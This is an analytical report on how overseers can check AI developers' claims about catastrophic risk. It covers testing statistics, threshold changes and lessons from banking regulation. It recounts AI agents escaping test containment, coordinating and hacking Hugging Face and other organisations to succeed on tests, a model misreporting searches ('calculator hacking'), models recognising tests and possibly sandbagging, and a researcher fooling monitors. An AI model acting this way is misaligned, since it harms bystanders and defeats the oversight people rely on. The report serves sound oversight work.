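Claim 7 rests mostly on the care Anthropic took over the list. Its staff thought at length about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, wrote down the possibilities they could see, and argued that each is unlikely or that safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's earlier *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which covers Mythos Preview, adds a little support. It listed six pathways, discussed others and set out observations that could change Anthropic's assessment. Those observations are useful to an overseer because Anthropic committed to them before seeing the evidence. The later list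 has eight pathways, and though the difference may reflect only how Anthropic grouped them, it shows that the list depends on choices.

Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7 and describes a pattern in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic picks the clearest form of a broad danger, shows that this form is unlikely, and infers that the broad danger is unlikely too. For example, one might argue that a model seeking lasting independence would most obviously copy itself to outside computers, that staff would notice, and that lasting independence is therefore improbable. This inference fails if there is a less obvious route, and a capable model would have strong reason to look for one.

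He also compares the eight pathways to test questions. To find out whether a model has learned a subject, researchers test it on questions it never saw in training, because a good score on familiar ones proves little. Anthropic designed its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, so their success against those pathways is weak evidence of how they would handle a threat that nobody had prepared for.

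The definition of the threat leaves out more than the list does. Anthropic's misalignment chapter covers only deliberate tampering, so it excludes careless code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz relays a point from the researcher Nate Soares that a well-meaning AI could still create a misaligned one through sloppiness, for instance when it starts other agents or trains a new model. Mowshowitz thinks most of the harm in OpenAI's Hugging Face case, including damage to a training process, was incidental in this way. Anthropic can reasonably treat such failures as a separate subject, but someone still has to assess them.

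Several findings would count against Claim 7. An outside specialist might describe a plausible ninth pathway with large expected harm. A small incident might follow a route outside the eight pathways that could do much more damage with a stronger model. Or Anthropic might find that its safeguards work much worse against a threat invented after they were built. An overseer could test the last possibility by asking a separate team to devise a new pathway, keeping it secret from the people who run the safeguards, and then trying a harmless version of it.

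### Thresholds that changed as models approached them

Anthropic reworded two of its capability thresholds in 2026, after its models had come close to them.

One threshold concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, which version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined as weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make these weapons, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant people but do not meet the new threshold. On a plain reading, those models might well have met the old threshold.

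The other concerns automated AI research. In the February policy, Anthropic set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By August, the threshold was automation doubling the pace of progress from its rate before AI sped it up. The required speedup is nearly the same, but the new wording explicitly requires automation to be the cause, and it is hard to measure how much of a speedup is due to automation.

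In November 2026 METR published an investigation of this question at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the acceleration. If AI accounts for 60% of the increase, then a doubling of the overall pace means that AI alone has raised it to 1.6 times the old rate, which is below the August threshold, while a tripling means 2.2 times, which is above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", though another careful reader could accept the same measurements and disagree.

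Anthropic also sets the pass mark on some tests. It built a benchmark, CoBench, from problems that its own staff had already solved, and measures how many of them a model can trace to their root cause. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could fully replace its research staff. It also removed the problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably, so the score understates the share of the original problems that a model can solve.

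The new definitions are more detailed, which is a fair reason for the change. A phrase such as "significantly help" is so vague that two assessors could apply it to the same test results and disagree. Amodei defends the RSP changes in general by saying that the company needs flexibility. Mowshowitz's only objection to the new research threshold is that it is harder to read. For weapons, he thinks a model substituting for expertise is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries that Anthropic will now overlook other ways a model could help.

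His larger complaint is about when developers change thresholds. Thresholds were originally meant to settle in advance what a company would do if a model reached them. He now expects developers to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act cautiously when a model looks dangerous without crossing it. He accepts that developers will not adopt strict rules if they can never loosen them. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule while a model is approaching the threshold, even if following the old rule seems pointless in that case, because people in a hurry to release a product will find reasons to disregard it.

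OpenAI provides a partial counterexample, because it applied an existing threshold to its own model and accepted that the threshold required stronger safeguards. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical cybersecurity threshold in its existing Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says this means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

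OpenAI had already said in August, however, that it was rewriting the framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it did so because models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. The changes it described make its practice stricter by adding monitoring and applying safeguards earlier in development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for that monitoring at about 20%. But a company can tighten its safeguards and loosen a threshold in the same document. An overseer can check for this by applying the old and new threshold definitions to each new model. If a model crosses only the old threshold, the developer should have to explain why others should believe it did not change the threshold to let that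 model through.

### Looking beyond the developer's list

An auditor who checks only the risks on a developer's list cannot find the missing ones, just as an auditor who samples only recorded sales cannot find unrecorded ones. Outside reviews often follow the developer's division of the subject. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. A reviewer with that kind of assignment can find errors in the section but has no reason to ask about sections Anthropic never wrote.

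The list of pathways also affects which evidence reaches the auditor. Anthropic instructs its internal monitors to look for deception, sabotage, attempts to weaken security, attempts to avoid observation, and anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. Human researchers review about 50 of the flagged cases a week. A new kind of harm might fall under one of the general headings, but if it does not, the monitors have no instruction to flag it, and an auditor who samples their alerts will not see it.

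Mowshowitz suggests telling the monitors to flag anything they cannot explain. He would also have them check a small random sample of activity that looks harmless, because Anthropic currently skips some kinds of activity entirely. Both changes would produce false alarms, and filtering those out risks discarding real alarms. Anthropic's second filtering stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real ones.

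Catalogues compiled by outsiders are another place to start. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, collected known sources of risk from every stage of an AI model's life, including its testing. They recommend using experienced specialists and checklists together. They warn that their catalogue is not exhaustive, but an overseer could go through it and ask the developer to explain each entry its assessment left out.

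An overseer can also write its own threat model before reading the developer's. METR did something like this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR chose the threat, which it calls rogue deployment, and assessed all four companies for it.

If two teams draw up lists independently, their overlap gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches:

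estimated total = (threats on list A × threats on list B) ÷ threats on both lists

Suppose the developer lists eight threats, an outside team lists ten, and five appear on both lists. The estimated total is 8 × 10 ÷ 5 = 16. Together the teams have named 13, so about three are probably missing from both lists. But the formula assumes that the teams think independently and that every threat is equally easy to spot. If both teams have read the same papers, all eight of the developer's threats may appear on the outside list. The estimate is then 8 × 10 ÷ 8 = 10, which suggests that nothing is missing, even if both teams have overlooked the same threats. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that the lists are complete, though a high one is still a good reason to keep looking.

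Most of these methods begin with harms, but beginning with access is sometimes easier. Assessors can take each network connection, account and tool that a model can reach and ask what would happen if the model used it in the worst way. This works even if nobody can say why a model would do so. It also helps assessors notice places that a list of harms tends to miss, such as test environments and contractors' accounts.

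People with inside access can find weaknesses that a review of documents would miss. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company, though none as severe as those it already knew about. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

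### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 test how well developers identify risks. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. The Russian magazine Профиль reported in *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* that some of the tasks were deliberately impossible. The models got out through weaknesses in OpenAI's systems and broke into Hugging Face, where they gained access to a limited set of data and several accounts.

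Cyber-attacks were on OpenAI's list of risks, and the test was meant to measure the models' ability to carry them out. OpenAI had also recognised that the models needed containing, since it had tried to isolate them. But it wrongly assumed that the isolation would hold against the models under test. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its safety assumptions were not strong enough.

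By OpenAI's later account, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI does not appear to have known about it until Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and took responsibility the next day, eight days after the attack ended.

METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's framework does not describe this behavior. The early explanation was that the agents broke in to get the answers to their tasks, but METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Under either explanation, the break-in was a means of succeeding in a test.

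### Anthropic's breaches

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment had left the models connected to the internet. According to Mowshowitz, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times.

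None of Anthropic's eight pathways describes a model that attacks an unrelated organisation while trying to complete a task. The assumptions that the test environment was closed and that Anthropic would notice if it was open both failed. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin a search, and the company published its findings a week later.

At first Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked this back. A separate case shows why misconfiguration was an inadequate explanation. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that AISI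 had deliberately given the model internet access, so there was no misconfiguration to blame. The assumption that failed was that the model would do only what it had permission to do.

### Unlisted and underrated hazards

The contractor gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers is useful to compare with these incidents because biological weapons had been near the top of Anthropic's list of hazards for years.

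| Incident | What the developer had assessed | Assumption that failed | Who noticed | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Cyber capability | The test environment would contain the models | Hugging Face | OpenAI took responsibility 8 days after the attack ended |
| Anthropic's three breached organisations | Misalignment, through listed pathways | The environment was closed, and staff would notice if it was not | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months after the earliest breach |
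| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Misalignment, through listed pathways | The model would respect the limits of its task | AISI | 4 August 2026 |
| Unscreened contractor conversations | Biological weapons | The classifiers covered this traffic | Anthropic | About 4 months after the gap closed |

The classifier gap is a clear case of a developer underrating a hazard it had listed. Anthropic knew the danger and had a safeguard for it, but was wrong about where the safeguard ran. The error was large enough to change its conclusions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security-minded reading of the report, notes that Anthropic quietly revised its earlier assessment of non-novel weapons after the gap came to light. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now rates the February risk "low", up from "very low".

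OpenAI failed to contain its models, which is another risk it had underrated. Its framework lists the undermining of safeguards, but only as a research topic with no threshold, so no result could have triggered a response. Coordination among hundreds of agents is closer to an unlisted risk, because no category in the framework covers it.

Anthropic's breaches involved both an ordinary engineering fault and a gap in its risk assessment. The fault was a misconfigured test environment, which an overseer could have found by checking network records. The attack on a bystander exposed the gap. Anthropic had assessed whether its models would betray the company but had paid much less attention to whether they would harm strangers while doing what they treated as their job. An auditor could have verified every claim about the eight pathways without considering that risk.

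More testing of safeguards can reveal that a developer underrated a hazard on its list, but finding a hazard missing from the list takes people who did not write it, or an accident small enough to learn from. In 2026, most of the missing hazards were found through accidents. When OpenAI described its controls again in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it began with the containment of models during research, well before any release.

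## Why is a claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely hard to verify?

A developer that has identified the right hazard usually concludes that it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An overseer could try to check this by testing the model many times and counting the dangerous responses. That works well for a failure that happens once in a hundred uses, but much less well for one that happens once in a million.

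### The rule of three

Suppose a model behaves dangerously with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, an overseer cannot conclude that *p* is zero, because a model with a small *p* would often pass too. But it can rule out any *p* so large that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest value it cannot rule out satisfies:

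(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

When no failures occur in a series of trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of trials. An auditor needs 299 clean records to rule out an error rate of 1% at the same confidence level. For an AI system, 3,000 clean trials show only that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and an overseer would need about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million.

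An upper bound of 0.1% on a model's failure rate gives little assurance when the model is heavily used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate just under 0.1% would mean almost a million failures daily.

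Jones and colleagues try to get more information out of a small test. For each query, they estimate how likely the model is to fail if someone asks it many times, rather than recording only whether the model failed. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the set of queries grows, so the researchers can extrapolate from the ten highest to a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts apply to real use only if the test queries resemble the real ones.

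### What breaks the rule for AI models

The rule of three assumes independent observations, which has been a problem in medical research too. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* pooled three trials in which young children received fluoride varnish, often several times each. None of the children had an adverse event related to the trial. But a child who tolerates one application will probably tolerate the next, so the applications were not independent. The researchers could not measure this correlation without any events to analyse, so they calculated the bound for three assumed levels of correlation, from none to complete.

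An AI developer has the same difficulty if it produces 3,000 test prompts by rewording 30 scenarios a hundred times each. If the rewording doesn't affect how the model responds, the developer has run only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. No one can tell from the clean results alone which figure is right.

The rule also assumes that testers recognise every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports zero events. If a grading program misses half of a model's dangerous answers at random, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ *n*.

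A more serious problem is that the tests may not resemble real use. Developers often choose unusually difficult or hostile prompts, which are good for finding weaknesses but bad for estimating how often the model will fail in practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried using real conversations at OpenAI instead. They took the openings of conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved in the ways they were tracking. Their predictions correlated strongly with the rates they measured after release.

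The researchers' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. They predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might fix. But they acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once would be about 10%. A model with a new tool might also fail in ways that old conversations do not reveal.

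Models can also often recognise tests. In the OpenAI experiments, GPT-5.2 classified as tests at least 98.9% of runs from each type of traditional test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It recognised most of the tests from exam-style questions and other obvious cues.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's explicit reasoning about being evaluated changes its behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which such reasoning reduced models' covert actions and removing it increased them. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they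 specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

A common way to check whether a model recognises tests is to count how often it states that it is in one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that the model Beam does this about as often in safety tests as in ordinary use, except in tests of jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic concedes that, in its own simulated audits, choosing transcripts without such statements is "far from enough" to rule out subtler awareness. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, even three million trials without misbehaviour would not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

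### How much testing would be enough?

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common target for critical equipment in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that a complex program met such a target.

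They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is then:

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run without failure for a given time has an even chance of running that long again without failure. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, if the copies' hours counted as independent evidence.

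An observer who already has good reason to trust a program needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from that earlier trust. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test starts.

A developer's good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that its next product will be safe. If a method has produced *n* safe products in *n* attempts, and an observer began with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that the next product is safe is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is optimistic for AI models whose abilities grow with each release.

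Fixing failures as they appear does not solve the problem either, because common faults appear first and rare ones remain. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but engineers had to worry more about whether they could trust the test equipment. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

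### The chance that the argument is wrong

Since a developer can't establish a risk of one in a million by testing alone, it has to rely on an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument of this kind gives the probability of catastrophe only on the condition that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

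P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The developer's report gives P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if the developer's argument is sound. To estimate the overall risk, the overseer also needs P(not A), the probability that the argument is flawed, and P(X | not A), the probability of a catastrophe if it is.

Suppose a developer claims a risk of 1 in a million. There is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. Then:

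P(X) = (0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

The risk is about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer had claimed a risk of 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million, the total would still be about 10 in a million.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it. They divide the possible failures into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. American scientists made a modelling error before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. Although they understood the relevant theory and knew the stakes, their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy, so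 the test yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4–8 they expected.

Another example is a safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator in the United States. One worry was that its collisions might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists estimated the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions in space, but if it had not survived, nobody would be alive to observe that. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this in 2005. Their corrected estimate was still extremely low, but the experts who approved the original report had missed the flaw.

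AI developers have found mistakes in their own work too. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks at that model's level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

According to Ord and colleagues, doubt about an argument for a tiny probability raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. This is their reply to the objection that a flawed argument might just as easily have overstated the risk. The most extreme claims are therefore the least informative. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a risk analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole would cause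 a disaster there, but no human argument is reliable enough for that number to be the overall risk.

The formula's main weakness is that nobody knows P(X | not A). The 1 in 1,000 above is only an illustration, so an overseer should not treat 11 in a million as a measurement. But the formula does show that if a developer's main argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the developer can support a total risk near 1 in a million only by showing that the risk is well below 1 in 10,000 even if that argument fails.

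### Reviewers and shared blind spots

An outside reviewer can reduce the chance that a flawed argument is approved. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of flaws and never rejects a sound argument. Of 100,000 arguments like the developer's, 1,000 are flawed. The reviewer rejects 800 of these and approves the other 200, along with the 99,000 sound ones. About 0.2% of the approved arguments are flawed, so the risk falls from 11 in a million before review to about 3 in a million after approval.

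This works only if the reviewer can see the flaw. If the developer and the reviewer have both missed the same route to catastrophe, the reviewer will approve the flawed argument as readily as a sound one. Their approval then provides no information, so the risk stays at 11 in a million.

| Review | Approved arguments that are flawed | Risk per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 11 |
| One reviewer who catches 80% of flaws | 0.2% | 3 |
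| A second reviewer who catches 80% of the remaining flaws | 0.04% | 1.4 |
| One reviewer, who shares half the flaws as omissions and catches 80% of the rest | 0.6% | 7 |
| One reviewer, who shares every flaw as an omission | 1% | 11 |

The row with two reviewers is optimistic. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions will fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini report that this helps much less than it would if the versions failed independently. Teams make similar mistakes, and even versions that share nothing tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini agree in *Modelling software design diversity* that separate versions bring some improvement, though experts dispute how much.

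Reviewers also tend to miss the same flaws, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose two reviewers work independently and each misses 20% of flaws on average. If every flaw were equally hard to find, 4% would get past both. But suppose each reviewer misses 5% of the easy flaws, which make up three-quarters of the total, and 65% of the hard ones. Each still misses 20% on average, but nearly 11% of all flaws now get past both, and most of those are hard ones. An unfamiliar threat that a developer has overlooked is likely to be hard for reviewers to find too.

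A separate argument for the same conclusion can therefore be worth more than another review of the original one. Ord and colleagues commend the Large Hadron Collider analysis for offering several. The first was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that black holes that did not evaporate would be unable to shed their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. The third, in case both of those failed, was that the survival of certain dense stars showed that black holes could not consume the Earth quickly. The parts of Anthropic's misalignment argument are less independent, because several of them depend on the claim that Anthropic's models lack strong covert capabilities.

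### Losses that the developer would not pay for

Developers have many reasons to prevent ordinary failures. If a model leaks customers' data, the customers complain, leave or sue, and the developer bears much of the cost. But most of the loss from a catastrophe falls on other people, and no payment could compensate those who died. The loss could also far exceed everything the company owns. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof, because no court could make it pay the full amount.

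Suppose a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of damage and the developer is worth $1 trillion. A review that reduces the risk from 11 in a million to 3 in a million prevents an expected loss of $80 million, but the developer would bear only $8 million of that loss. If the review costs $20 million, it is worthwhile for society but loses money for the developer's shareholders. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the review would benefit society ten times as much, but the developer's benefit would still be $8 million.

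A developer that skipped the review would almost certainly see no visible consequences, and it would benefit immediately from releasing its model sooner. In a related discussion of who should help set safety standards, Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists would also be harmed by a loss of control over AI, but gain much less than company employees do from going faster.

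Developers have motives besides commercial self-interest. Their staff would also suffer in a catastrophe, many of them care about preventing one, and Anthropic gave up some of its lead by delaying the release of its Mythos-class models. But an overseer should not assume that commercial self-interest will make a developer careful about rare catastrophes just because it makes them careful about common faults.

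### Capability limits, near misses and qualitative judgement

A developer can avoid some of these problems by showing that its model cannot carry out a step the catastrophe requires. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argued partly in this way, citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks as a reason to think it could not undermine Anthropic's assessment of it. An overseer can check this kind of claim with far fewer trials, because the claim is that the model nearly always fails. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, its success rate is probably below 1%. Such evidence also lowers P(X | not A), since an incapable model can do little harm even if the developer has misjudged its intentions.

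This is the best of the replies for weaker models, but it has limits. A model that succeeds only 1% of the time is likely to succeed at least once if it can try thousands of times. The measured success rate might also be too low, because the model is deliberately underperforming or because someone could get better results from it with better tools. The step the model fails at might not be necessary, since the analysis may have omitted a route that avoids it. And the argument stops working as models improve, so developers will be least able to use it when the risks are greatest.

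Near misses also provide evidence. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common disasters that the same reasoning predicts. Suppose a developer estimates a yearly risk of 1 in a million by multiplying a 1-in-1,000 chance that AI agents escape a test and attack outsiders by a 1-in-1,000 chance that such an attack becomes a catastrophe. The attacks of July 2026 would make the first number very hard to defend. If such attacks are close to certain each year, the same reasoning gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000.

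It is easier to use near misses to show that an estimate of catastrophic risk is too low than to confirm that it is good. A year with no reported near misses might mean only that nobody noticed them, and some catastrophes may have no smaller version that would serve as a warning. Banks have a similar shortage of data when they model rare losses.

The remaining reply is to give up numerical estimates. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) notes that nuclear regulators can calculate probabilities because they focus on a limited set of accidents that damage the reactor core, while AI risks are broader and vaguer. Karnofsky thinks that well-grounded risk management could take decades to develop, and that developers should meanwhile adopt provisional commitments and revise them often. Developers already state their conclusions in words. Anthropic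 (2025), for example, described the risk of misaligned autonomous actions by Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible".

Describing a risk in words instead of numbers avoids false precision but doesn't remove the uncertainty. One reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and both could approve the same report. Cotra complains that developers' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and would rather developers published much more evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice.

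An engineer who argues that one set of safety practices gives better assurance than another has to claim that it leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini disagree with engineers who reject numbers as a temptation to self-delusion, though they respect them. They consider it useful when a calculation shows that there are only limited grounds for confidence.

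Regulators can also limit how much they rely on any one safeguard. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry in the early 1990s, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that required a lower risk also had to have separate protection. Where the evidence still falls short, Littlewood and Strigini say the authorities should either keep the system out of use or openly accept a less demanding requirement, as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. An overseer of AI could similarly report that the evidence supports a claim that the risk is below, say, 1 in 1,000, and let a government decide whether that is low enough.

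## What happened when other industries' regulators relied on companies' own assessments?

Brundage and colleagues argue for outside audits of AI developers partly because companies in other industries have a mixed record of "checking their own homework". Three well-documented cases are the rules that let banks measure their own risks, the US aviation regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and a safety case that the British military commissioned for its Nimrod aircraft. In all three, an overseer accepted a company's judgement about rare and severe losses and had some way of checking it.

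### Banks' own models

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and regulators agree common standards, set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's assets, with each asset weighted for risk. The Committee fixed the weights. Ordinary company loans all had a weight of 100%, so a €100 million loan required €8 million of capital whether the borrower was a water company or a struggling airline. Banks therefore had a reason to lend to the airline instead, because it would pay more interest.

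The second Basel accord, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks replace the fixed weights with weights based on their own models. For each loan, the bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that the bank would lose. The Committee sets the formula that turns these estimates into a risk weight, but the bank controls most of the inputs.

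The Committee published some illustrative weights for a company loan with two and a half years to run, on which the bank would lose 45% after a default:

| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Risk weight | Capital for a €100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 49% | €4.0 million |
| 0.5% | 70% | €5.6 million |
| 1% | 92% | €7.4 million |
| 2% | 115% | €9.2 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate of the chance of default from 1% to 0.5% can hold €1.8 million less capital against this loan. The borrower will almost certainly repay under either estimate, so a supervisor would need the results of more than a thousand similar loans to tell which estimate was right.

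German supervisors checked banks' models extensively. They certified each model and audited banks on site, and a bank had to use a model for its own lending decisions for at least three years before using it to set capital. Banks also had to compare their estimates with actual defaults each year. Only the largest banks thought this was worth the trouble. In the 2015 draft of *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a study of the German reform, Behn, Haselmann and Vig counted 45 applicants among 1,603 banks, though those 45 made about half of the loans in the sample. Many of the 45 each ran more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total, all of which had to be kept under review.

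### Different estimates for the same borrower

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), the later version of the study, examines whether banks' estimates changed once their capital requirements depended on them. German supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years each large bank had some loans under the new rules and others awaiting approval. Banks estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected their capital requirements.

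This let the researchers compare two banks that had lent to the same firm in the same year, where one bank's loan was in an approved portfolio and the other's was not. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default. The estimates were 22 to 29% lower for loans in approved portfolios, where they counted towards capital, and this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%. Interest rates on those loans were no lower, so the banks did not price them as if they were safer.

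The estimates were also lower than the actual default rates. In the 2015 draft, the average estimate for loans under the banks' own models was 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of those loans defaulted each year from 2008 to 2012. In the later version, Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

When an existing loan moved to the new rules, the bank's estimate of its default risk did not change significantly, so a supervisor looking for falsified numbers might have found none. The problem was concentrated in new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were further below actual default rates than estimates for loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for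 hitting it. The underestimates were largest where a bank had the most to gain, and they were larger under the advanced version of the rules, which gave banks more discretion. The researchers think the most natural explanation is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital. They did not weigh this against possible benefits of the reform, such as extra lending.

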